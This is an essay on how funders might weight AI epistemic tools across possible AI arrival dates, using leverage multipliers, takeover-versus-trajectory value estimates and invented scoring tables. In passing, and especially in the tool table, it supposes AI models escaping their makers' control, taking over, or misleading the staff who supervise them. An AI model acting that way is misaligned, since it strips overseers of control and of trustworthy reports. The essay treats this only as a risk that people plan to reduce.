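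For a funder, it matters more that this software is easy to copy. In autumn 2025, the time people spent building their forecasting bots had almost no correlation with their scores, and in spring 2026 hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots. Forecasting also fails the industry test more clearly every month. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, FutureSearch had made 6% since June on $100,000 of its own money by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market.

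### Work that should outlast several generations of models

Finnveden's 2024 list of durable projects has held up better than the prompts. It includes a forecasting system in which one AI would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and another would read the paper the next day and score the forecasts. He worried that the models weren't yet good enough to make this easy.

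Much of it now exists. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench collects questions and outcomes every night, and Metaculus runs a two-week contest on automatically generated questions that resolve quickly. More than half of the bot makers Metaculus surveyed said the contest helped them improve their bots. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that its models also write their own questions. The project passed the compute test, but start-ups now have their own reasons to do it. A charity could still pay for questions that start-ups neglect, such as whether a new law will be enforced.

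Benchmarks have also multiplied, with two live tests, ProphetArena and FutureX, joining *ForecastBench* and Metaculus' tournaments. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) used the two new tests to compare forecasting software on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. But such benchmarks need upkeep. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, two years after the last ones.

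The questions leaders most need answered are still poorly covered. To learn how well AI predicts the effects of a decision, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which nobody can do with a real election. Forecasts about AI itself are also weak. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. A benchmark for such questions would help on any timeline, because even its first results would show leaders when to distrust a forecast.

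Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting known mistakes in past decisions to train tools that help people avoid new ones. They add that a prize for a better benchmark might do more than collecting data directly. Both the collection and the benchmark remain useful when a better model appears, because that model can be trained on the collection and tested on the benchmark.

### Models that know nothing of the recent past

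Dated training data is the least complete item on Finnveden's list. To test ten-year forecasts on the events of 2026, researchers would need a model trained on nothing written after 2016. Finnveden would like a competent model with no data from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300. Researchers could use it to test which ways of reasoning lead to good long-range forecasts.

Start-ups already test their AIs on old questions using snapshots of past news, but the underlying model may know the answers. Telling it to forget them doesn't work. Metaculus cites an experiment that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the answers. Metaculus also distrusts several claims that AI matches superforecasters, because they rest on questions that were already settled and the answers may have leaked to the models.

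Dating web pages strictly is difficult, partly because websites update old articles without changing the date. Halawi and colleagues used only a few sites whose dates were easy to establish, which shut their system out of most of the web. Finnveden suggests checking whether a page appears in old copies of the web, and he points out that the dating needn't be perfect. The model loses little if the method wrongly excludes some old pages, but a new page that passes as old can give away an answer.

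The cleanest solution would be Finnveden's training in date order, if developers also saved copies of the model along the way. Nobody knew in 2024 whether this would make the model worse, so a company would have to run small trials and commit before starting a large training run. A model with a cutoff a century or more ago would also need a great deal of AI-written text, because too little old text survives, and the AI-written text could reveal later events.

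Astral Codex Ten calls an AI with no knowledge of modern events the "dream" set-up for testing long-range forecasts. Such a model would take years to arrange, so it would be little help to anyone who expects the main decisions in 2027. A funder who expects them in the late 2030s has time to use it, and would otherwise have no quick way to check whether AI can forecast events ten years ahead.

### Experiments on people can't wait

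Finnveden's experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth, and which mislead them, pass the compute test most clearly. Researchers can have a model with an early training cutoff forecast events that have already happened, but people already know how those events turned out. Testing how AI advice affects people's year-ahead forecasts therefore takes a year, however good the models become.

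Researchers have done part of this work. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. The study shows that AI can help, but it doesn't show which arguments helped or whether people would notice if an assistant were trying to mislead them.

AI companies have reasons to study the related problem of how people can check the work of AI that knows more than they do. Finnveden thinks the results may differ between technical questions, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw, and political ones, such as what would follow if the United States made a deal with China on AI. The companies have less reason to study political questions, which are the ones ministers face.

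A year-long experiment that began in January 2027 would produce results in early 2028. If the AI Futures team's dates are right, there would be time for at most one such experiment, and its results might arrive after AI had overtaken the best human researchers. If Ord's median forecast is right, there would be time for about ten, and researchers could correct the mistakes of each one in the next.

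## How much weight to give each possible arrival date

A funder who doesn't know whether there is time for one year-long experiment or ten has to decide how much weight to give each possibility. The weight of an arrival date is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. Leverage matters because the same grant might do far more good in one case than in the other.

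Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2028 and a 75% chance that it arrives in 2040. A $1 million grant would do 6 units of good if AI arrives in 2028, when few other people have prepared, and 1 unit if it arrives in 2040, after many others have joined in. Multiplying each probability by the good done gives a weight of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for 2028 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for 2040, so the less likely date gets two-thirds of the total weight. A plan made only for 2040, the funder's median date, would miss most of the good the grant could be expected to do.

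The median can also mislead by making slow projects look hopeless. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. This calculation assumes equal leverage at every date, but Ord expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

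### Levin's weighted distribution

In mid-2026 Trevor Levin worked through a set of weights in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He argues that planners should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some have probably been made already, and others will come shortly before or after the arrival of AI that could wipe out humanity. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve civilisation.

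Levin defines a period's "decision importance" as the share of these decisions that falls in it, weighted by how much they matter. He took his figures from Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt gave a similar date, 2030 or 2031, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. But the decision importance Greenblatt endorsed in conversation falls later, with 60% of it in 2033 or afterwards.

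Levin then multiplied the importance of each period's decisions by an estimate of leverage. Compared with work aimed at 2029–2036, he gave work aimed at earlier years three times the weight and work aimed at later years a third of the weight.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
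| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, so Levin divided each by that total to make the shares sum to 100%. The years before 2029 had the least decision importance but end up with the most weight, while the years after 2036 go from the most to the least. If the weight is spread evenly within each period, the midpoint moves from the end of 2034 to early 2030. Yet a funder who planned for 2030 would be preparing for a period with only 24% of the weight.

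Levin compares starting a policy job at once with first spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree, which makes the person 40% more effective each year until its benefit ends in 2036. On Greenblatt's figures for decision importance, someone who starts at once works through 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. The student misses the first 15 points but is 40% more effective during the other 45, which is worth 63, so the degree is the better choice. With the leverage multipliers, starting at once is better, because it is worth 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 and the degree is worth 43 × 1.4 = 60. The same calculation applies to a tool that takes two years longer to build than its rival and then works 40% better.

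Levin warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey. He also thinks the arguments for a bigger gap between the multipliers for early and late dates are about as good as those for a smaller one. Multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 would give the years before 2029 a 32% share of the weight, and multipliers of 5, 1, 1 and 1/5 would give them 59%.

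The decision importance figures are no more certain, since they are one researcher's rough judgement. They also predate METR's November assessment of progress at Anthropic. A funder who responded to that assessment by doubling the importance of the years before 2029 to 30%, and cutting that of the years after 2036 to 25%, would give the early period 63% of the weight. The multiplier of 3 makes the result very sensitive to news about the next two years.

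The two columns also don't fit together well, because decision importance depends on when decisions happen, while the arguments for extra leverage mostly depend on when AI arrives. These dates can be years apart. If AI automates AI research in 2031, people may still be making very important decisions about its use in 2037. Levin's sum gives those decisions a multiplier of 1/3, as if the world had had a long, calm period to prepare, when it would have had only five years. His 13% for the years after 2036 is therefore probably too low, though nobody has calculated by how much.

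The post drew little scrutiny. A recent graduate who replied to it found the specific numbers clarifying, but didn't suggest different ones.

### Neglectedness and tractability

Levin gives two reasons for the extra weight on early dates, both condensed from Greenblatt. One is neglectedness, meaning few other people are working on the problem. If AI arrives late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have turned their attention to it, and existing work will have had longer to produce results. The other is tractability, or how much progress extra effort brings. People preparing for AI in 2028 probably know which countries and companies will build it, which techniques they will use and who will be in government, while people preparing for 2040 have to guess.

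Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on both ideas a decade before he co-wrote Forethought's case for speeding up AI tools. He compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon" (S), within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later" (L), in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on S, relative to L, is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

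Here p is the probability of each case, n measures how relevant today's work will be to the problem that people eventually face, and r is the total resources people will have spent on the problem by the time they need a solution. A larger r lowers the weight because extra work counts for less when there is already a lot of it. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort raises the chance of solving it by about the same amount. Under this assumption, an extra year of one researcher's time does ten times as much good on top of 1,000 such years as on top of 10,000.

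People at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, estimated how an early arrival of AI compares with a later one. By their median estimates, an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and a later arrival would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for an early arrival was about three times as valuable even though an early arrival was much less likely. But one person thought a later arrival would receive only 1.4 times the resources. With that figure the result falls to 0.46, and work for a later arrival is more valuable.

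Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on a problem attracts more work and keeps growing exponentially until people need the answer. Adding 1% to the work done so far would then make the total 1% higher at every later date, so the calculation depends on past work and not on future resources. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on L as on S. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on L, the later problem, was about one and a half times as valuable as work on S. He designed the two calculations to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

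The same distinction applies to epistemic tools. A forecasting assistant for a ministry is like the work in Cotton-Barratt's main calculation, because it helps with current decisions and brings in few new users. A public reliability record is closer to the growth version because its readers attract more readers, so early arrival dates should get less extra weight. This holds only if the growth lasts, and Community Notes stopped adding writers about three and a half years after launch.

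Levin's multipliers imply that work aimed at the years before 2029 has nine times the leverage of work aimed at the years after 2036. That is near the high end of the guesses in a forum discussion that drew on Cotton-Barratt's model, where one commenter guessed that leverage falls about tenfold per decade and another preferred three to five times but didn't think ten was crazy. The first commenter reasoned that later work loses a factor of twenty because the problem is less neglected, but gains a factor of two in tractability, because more effort on a hard problem should give a better chance of solving it.

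Delaney's *What timelines to act on* points out that someone who prepares for an early arrival can change plans if AI turns out to be late, whereas someone who prepared only for a late one has no time left to change. The right weight also depends on how dangerous AI would be at each arrival date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 60% of the total risk, which is a reason to concentrate on it. But if catastrophe is nearly certain whenever AI arrives early, extra work on that case changes little, and the effort might do more good in preparing for a later arrival, where humanity has a chance.

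Delaney also lists work that has to happen in sequence, such as some international agreements. In an article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compares such work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Hiring more builders in the last year can't make up for a late start. Finnveden's experiments also have to happen in sequence, because each round depends on the mistakes of the one before, and so does earning the public's trust. This is a reason to start slow work now, but that work is useful only if AI arrives late enough for people to finish it.

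Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That date is around 2028 or 2029 on Kokotajlo's March forecast and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and agrees that in theory a planner should weigh every date. People are also in a position to do different things, so staff at AI companies should lean towards earlier dates than students.

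### MacAskill and Taylor's rival estimate

In January 2026, months before Levin's post, MacAskill and Taylor argued in a Forethought research note that how much extra weight to give early dates depends on what the work is for. Work can affect the long-term future by making an AI takeover less likely, which they call "takeover impact", or by making the future better if no takeover happens, which they call "trajectory impact". Their examples of trajectory impact are preventing coups carried out with AI and improving societal epistemics, meaning how well a society works out what is true.

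Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the formula behind this:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.25. A strategic assistant that raises P to 82% adds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 to the expected value of the future. A moral-reasoning tool that instead raises K to 0.26 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

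The formula shows why leverage varies with the date. Cutting takeover risk is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good, and improving that future is worth more if people are likely to reach it. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated K for three dates on which AI might fully automate AI research, by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well.

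| Factor | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
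| Society thinks its values through well and different groups strike good bargains | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Stated product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |
| Recomputed product | 0.210 / 0.275 / 0.157 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

Taylor's figure of 76% is an example of how they calculated these numbers. If AI arrives in 2027, she gives China a 10% chance and the United States an 85% chance of getting a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She thinks such a lead would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time if China had it and 22% of the time if the United States had it. The risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%.

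Both authors' value estimates are highest for 2035. A takeoff in 2027 would probably be fast and leave the world little time to prevent a seizure of power. By 2045 the world would be better prepared, but they think China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and they expect the future to be worse if an authoritarian government shapes it.

Recomputing the products mainly changes Taylor's figure for 2045, whose four factors multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but the order of the three dates stays the same. MacAskill's figures differ from Taylor's by much more. They are roughly a quarter as large, mostly because he sets a higher bar for good enough values. On his numbers, a given cut in takeover risk is worth about a quarter as much, which would favour tools that improve the future over tools that prevent a takeover.

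The estimates imply that a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) if AI came then. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and a funder with more time could eventually hire AI workers in large numbers. They therefore suggest that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. This reasoning applies less to a funder with only enough money for one tool, who could spend it all within a year if the right team were available.

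For trajectory impact, they tentatively recommend focusing on dates such as 2045. They think people are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing one and the takeoff will probably be slower. They can't say whether there would also be more room to improve the future. People would understand the problems better by then and have more resources, but those who worry about AI's risks today might have less influence over its builders.

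The authors present the note as rough and describe several of the estimates as guesses whose basis they can't spell out. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the best date. They first expected later dates to be better, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chances mattered. The main lesson they want readers to take away is that the calculation should include the value of the future after avoiding a takeover. They also point out that the calculation covers only takeover impact, so the products above don't directly support their advice about trajectory impact.

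### Which dates favour the five tools

MacAskill and Taylor list better societal epistemics under trajectory impact, so their advice seems to favour epistemic tools for a late arrival. But the part of their argument that they are fairly confident about has a small effect. If the risk of takeover is 30% when AI arrives in 2027 and 10% when it arrives in 2045, the chance of reaching a future worth improving rises from 70% to 90%, which makes trajectory work 1.29 times as valuable for the later date. Levin's multipliers favour early dates by a factor of nine. For survival alone to cancel that, the risk of takeover in 2027 would have to be about 89%.

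A late arrival date therefore deserves more weight than an early one only if a tool can improve the future several times as much when it has longer to work. Some tools may meet that condition. In the invented example, the public reliability record's benefit was 16 times as large in the seventh year as in the third. For a tool without such growth, Levin's multipliers would still put more weight on early dates, even if all its benefit were trajectory impact. The survey behind his numbers wasn't about epistemic tools, so they may not apply well here.

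The split between takeover and trajectory impact also cuts across the five tools, since it depends on the questions people use them for.

| Tool | How it could lower takeover risk | How it could improve a future without a takeover | Arrival dates favoured by MacAskill and Taylor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting systems | Estimating whether a new model will escape its makers' control | Warning of wars and pandemics | Depends on the questions |
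| Strategic-analysis assistants | Advising a board on whether its AI is misaligned | Helping governments negotiate or prevent a coup | Mostly within 10 years |
| Claim-checking tools and reliability records | Checking what AI agents tell the staff who supervise them | Helping the public judge what is true | Mostly after 10 years or more |
| Moral and conceptual reasoning | Little direct effect | Improving people's values and the treatment of digital minds | After 10 years or more |
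| Benchmarks and dated data sets | Through the tools that developers train and test on them | Through the same tools | The same as those tools |

The advice for the strategic assistant is the opposite of the advice for the public claim checker, although both help people reason better. The advice for a claim checker used inside an AI company is also the opposite of the advice for the public one. The moral-reasoning tool is the clearest case for giving weight to a late arrival, because two of MacAskill and Taylor's four factors are about people's values and how well they think them through. MacAskill and Taylor both estimate that these two factors are the most likely to go wrong.

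In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because he thinks AI is riskier if it arrives early and that work in riskier worlds usually has more leverage. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should go to improving the future instead of preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage when AI arrives late. He accepted neither claim but said he was very uncertain. A reader of MacAskill and Taylor's note suspected instead that social pressures lead people to give medium and long timelines too little attention.

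Finnveden thinks reasonable beliefs about the danger would cut takeover risk by more than half, which suggests that improving judgement should count partly as reducing that risk. If he is right, a tool that led the few people in charge of the most advanced AI to hold such beliefs would be one of the most effective ways to reduce takeover risk. A funder who classed the tool as societal epistemics and planned it for 2045 would finish it long after those people had made the decisions it could have improved.

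## Choosing a mix of tools when the arrival date is unknown

After giving each period a weight, a funder still has to estimate how much good each tool would do if the main decisions fell in that period. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10 for three tools, all started in early 2027.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted weight | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
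| Weight adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Strategic-analysis assistant | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Public claim-checking system | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Benchmarks and dated data | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The unadjusted weights are Greenblatt's rough split of decision importance. The adjusted weights apply Levin's multipliers to that split, 3 for the years before 2029 and 1/3 for the years after 2036. The assistant scores highest at the start and lower as general models catch up. The claim-checking system starts with hardly any readers and gains them over the years. Benchmarks are moderately useful throughout but become slightly less so as their questions age.

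A tool's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the unadjusted weights, the assistant's total is 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 2.7.

| Tool | Total, unadjusted weights | Total, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-analysis assistant | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Public claim-checking system | 6.75 | 4.2 |
| Benchmarks and dated data | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The assistant and the claim-checking system swap places between the two columns, and benchmarks come second in both. The swap is due only to the extra weight on early dates.

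If the early multiplier is m and the late one stays at 1/3, the assistant's total before rescaling is 150m + 120 and the claim-checking system's is 15m + 393. These are equal when m is about 2. So a funder who thinks early work has less than twice the leverage of work aimed at 2029–2036 should start with the claim-checking system, and one who thinks it has clearly more than twice should start with the assistant. Very close to the tie, benchmarks narrowly beat both. Levin's 3 is not far above 2, given how little he trusts it. Without any discount for the years after 2036, the early multiplier would have to reach 4 before the assistant matched the claim-checking system.

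The result also depends on judgements that have nothing to do with when AI arrives. If officials are slow to trust the assistant, so that it scores 7 before 2029 instead of 10, its total on the adjusted weights drops from 5.5 to 4.2, level with the claim-checking system and well behind benchmarks. That has as much effect as cutting the multiplier from 3 to 2. If the public system stops growing early, as Community Notes did, and never scores above 4, its total on the unadjusted weights is 3.55, and benchmarks come first with 4.6.

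In this example, a funder who thought each set of weights equally likely to be right would expect 5.5 from the claim-checking system, 4.7 from benchmarks and 4.1 from the assistant. Benchmarks are therefore not the safe choice for an undecided funder, even though they come second under both sets of weights. The assistant comes first only for a funder who is at least three-quarters sure that the adjusted weights are right.

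### One funder and a whole field

The example so far has one funder buying one tool. Funders across a field make many grants, usually with diminishing returns, meaning the fifth grant to a tool adds less than the first.

Suppose the field has four equal grants, each tool's score measures the value of its first grant, and each further grant to the same tool adds half as much as the one before. With the unadjusted weights, the best order is claim-checking (6.75), benchmarks (4.6), claim-checking again (3.4) and the assistant (2.7). With the adjusted weights, it is the assistant (5.5), benchmarks (4.9), claim-checking (4.2) and the assistant again (2.8). Every tool gets at least one grant in both cases. Adjusting the weights reversed the lone funder's ranking, but here it moves only one of the four grants, from claim-checking to the assistant.

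If returns fell slowly, the weights would matter much more. If each grant added 90% as much as the one before, the claim-checking system would get all four grants under the unadjusted weights, and the assistant would get three under the adjusted ones. Evidence from forecasting suggests that returns can fall quickly, since the hours people spent on their bots in Metaculus's tournaments barely affected the scores. Public systems may behave differently at the start. A claim-checking site with too little money to attract readers may do almost nothing, so dividing a field's money very finely could leave the public system too small to work.

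A single funder can use the same reasoning by looking at what others already fund. If three other funders back assistants for officials, the next dollar probably does more good elsewhere, even if the funder expects AI next year.

Cotton-Barratt (2017) set out an early version of this idea in a talk to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. He divided the future into four scenarios:

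- If AI was less than 10 years away, there would be no time for long processes such as a doctorate. People already close to the important actors might help, but many others would have no useful way to engage.
- At 10 to 25 years, people could build careers, networks and academic fields.
- At 25 to 60 years, today's leading figures would be retiring, so solid foundations would matter more than speed.
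- Beyond that, nobody could predict the problems, and the best preparation would be broad institutions that help later generations work out what is true and act on it.

He wanted people to discuss together what the ideal portfolio would look like, and then to ask individually where the field falls short of it and what they are well placed to fix. He found fault with several simpler rules for choosing among scenarios. Doing whatever seems useful in every scenario misses some of the best opportunities, which people notice only when they picture a particular situation. Preparing for the likeliest scenario ignores leverage. Multiplying likelihood by leverage is better, but leverage falls as other people take the good opportunities, and one person may have a strong opening in two scenarios at once.

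A team is well placed to build a tool when it has a comparative advantage in building it, even if another team would do it better. Suppose a team of former officials could do 6 units of good by building an assistant or 5 by building benchmarks, and a university group could do 5 with an assistant or 1 with benchmarks. The officials are better at both, but the total is higher if they build the benchmarks and the university group builds the assistant (5 + 5 = 10) than if the two teams swap (6 + 1 = 7).

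Cotton-Barratt applied the same idea across time. People in 2040 will see the concrete problems of 2040 more clearly than anyone can now, so those problems should be left to them. People today are better placed to start things that grow. For epistemic tools, this favours starting a public reliability record now over designing the software that will run it in 2040.

### Hedging towards early dates

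In his March essay for Forethought, Ord argues for hedging against an early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probabilities alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes then. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more. He thinks people already working to make the arrival of AI go well are hedging strongly, and he sees a risk that they have gone further and are betting on an early date, though he isn't sure because it is hard to see the whole portfolio of work.

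Levin, writing in Multiplier, doubts that the AI safety field's mix is very far from the one his adjusted weights imply. A reader of Ord's essay thought the field hedges badly, because so much research on problems other than alignment seems to assume there will be years to act on it. Neither counts projects by the date they are meant for, so the disagreement rests on impressions. In the four-grant example, giving the assistant two grants is a hedge, while giving it all four is a bet that the main decisions will come before 2029, which is less than 50% likely even under the adjusted weights.

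In a podcast interview recorded on 2 July, Ord's median for transformative AI was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He said governments and the safety community as a whole should hedge by making sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but individuals can specialise.

His example is a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there are ten years to build them. The experts' disagreement doesn't entitle the mayor to pick the date that suits the budget. But the engineer who designs the earthworks can leave the evacuation plan to someone else.

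Ord was frustrated by advice that everybody should do only work that pays off within about a year. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin replied that he hadn't heard anyone put it so strongly, and Ord allowed that such statements might be meant as a nudge. Ord's objection extends the arithmetic of his book example. A five-year project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick one would still do eight times as much good after losing a fifth of its expected value.

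That calculation leaves out the extra leverage of early work, as Ord agreed when Wiblin read him Greenblatt's reply making that point. Applying Levin's multiplier of 3 to the quick project raises its value to 3, but the slow project still wins with 8. A slow project with less than a tenfold advantage might lose, because it has to be at least 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75, times as good as the quick one to break even. Ord expects many slow projects to fail such a test, and he guesses that about half the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should give way to quicker ones.

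Ord's examples of large multiples are movements and academic fields. Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has grown to more than 10,000 people in 17 years. When he first heard of AI governance ten years ago, it was one researcher's idea, and governments now compete for its specialists. These examples were chosen after they had succeeded, and projects that failed are harder to remember. A public claim-checking system might grow like a movement, or it might level off after three or four years. The case for funding one under a wide range of possible arrival dates depends on which is more likely, and Ord's argument can't show that.

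He also thinks people avoid slow projects for a bad reason. An author would feel foolish if transformative AI arrived while their book was at the printer, and people may avoid writing books to escape that feeling. But the chance of feeling foolish is a poor guide to which plan does the most good on average. A funder would make the same mistake by paying for an assistant mainly to avoid the embarrassment of a half-built public system in 2028.

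Ord worries more about governments, which he thinks pay far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early. This leaves a gap in epistemic tools for governments, the buyers least likely to ask for help.

### Work that keeps its value if the forecast is wrong

Greenblatt gave another reason for most people to focus on short timelines. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful and do little harm if AI comes late, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, a funder who is unsure when AI will arrive should lean towards tools suited to short timelines.

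Levin's comparison of investments partly supports this. A master's degree is flexible because the graduate can use it in almost any period after 2028. Research aimed at a late arrival is much less flexible because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then, and may guess wrong.

MacAskill and Taylor, writing for Forethought, agree that short-timeline work can build a community of researchers who move on to other problems if AI arrives late. But they add that putting off all long-timeline work has drawbacks.

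Ord's description of 2035 gives reason to doubt how much early work would still be useful if AI arrives late. The United States will have held at least two more presidential elections by then. Different companies may lead, perhaps after a crash, and China may have caught up in chips. He also thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies as the leading developers. An assistant built around the routines of today's leading AI company could by then have lost its customer. Ord concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to the details of today's world.

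Applied to the three tools, the claim holds up only in part.

| Tool | Built for early decisions, but AI arrives late | Built for late decisions, but AI arrives early |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-analysis assistant | The software ages, but its scored record survives, and so do officials' habits if the same people stay in office | Nobody has learned to trust it yet |
| Public claim-checking system | It may have been rushed, and readers may stay with it anyway | It has few readers, but AI companies could use its checked claims as test data |
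| Benchmarks and dated data | The tests may have become too easy, but the dated text is still good | People can use whatever exists by then |

Benchmarks keep most of their value whether AI arrives early or late. The assistant keeps more of its value if AI arrives late than if it arrives early, as Greenblatt would expect, but what remains lies mostly in its users and its record. A funder can preserve more of that value by publishing the forecasts and training officials in several offices.

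Early work can also do harm later. Cotton-Barratt suggested that each project should have one main scenario in mind and then check that it does no damage in the others. His example of such damage was telling everyone that AI would definitely arrive in five years. If it took 25, people would have stopped listening by the time the warning was true. This risk is especially high for epistemic tools, because they depend on being believed. If an assistant is sold to ministers in 2027 on the promise that everything will be decided by 2029, ministers may ignore it in 2033.

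The opposite argument to Greenblatt's is that a funder can build a quick tool later, since it is quick whenever someone starts it, whereas years of lost growth are hard to recover. Suppose the funder can pay for one tool in 2027 and another in 2029, and that a tool started in 2029 earns the same scores as before, but one period later. The total is the sum of the two tools' scores.

| Order | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Total, unadjusted | Total, adjusted |
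|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in 2027, claim-checking in 2029 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.95 | 7.6 |
| Claim-checking in 2027, assistant in 2029 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10.45 | 7.6 |

With one grant, the assistant scores clearly higher under the adjusted weights. If a second grant will follow, the two building orders tie under the adjusted weights, and starting with the claim-checking system scores much higher under the unadjusted weights. This is because an assistant built second would still be new in 2029–2032, when one built first would be ageing.

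The tie is fragile. If nobody in government had used an earlier version, officials might take longer to trust the assistant of 2029. If it scored 8 instead of 10 in its first period, the total for claim-checking first would fall to 7.1 on the adjusted weights, and starting with the assistant would be better again. Claim-checking first also requires the funder to be confident of still having money in 2029. A funder who leans towards early dates could sensibly spend most of the first grant on the assistant and a small part on publishing and dating checked claims, because time lost on that work can't be recovered later.

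### Signs that should change the mix

Forecasts will keep changing, and the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to revise its own every quarter. A funder could review the mix on the same schedule. Most revisions should change it only a little, though some observations would justify a larger shift. If a funder responded to METR's November assessment by putting 63% of the weight on the years before 2029, the assistant's total would rise to 7.1 and the claim-checking system's would fall to 3.0. But if returns halve with each grant, the best use of four grants would still be two for the assistant and one for each of the others, as it is under Levin's adjusted weights.

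The right mix of tools depends partly on whether AI gets much better at work whose results are hard to check. Ord notes that the recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a model can try a problem repeatedly and learn from each success. An AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He sees no clear account of how models will become superhuman at such work. If models start improving at research judgement or running a business as fast as they did at mathematics, money should move towards assistants that leaders can use at once. If these skills still lag far behind mathematics in 2029, money should move towards the public system.

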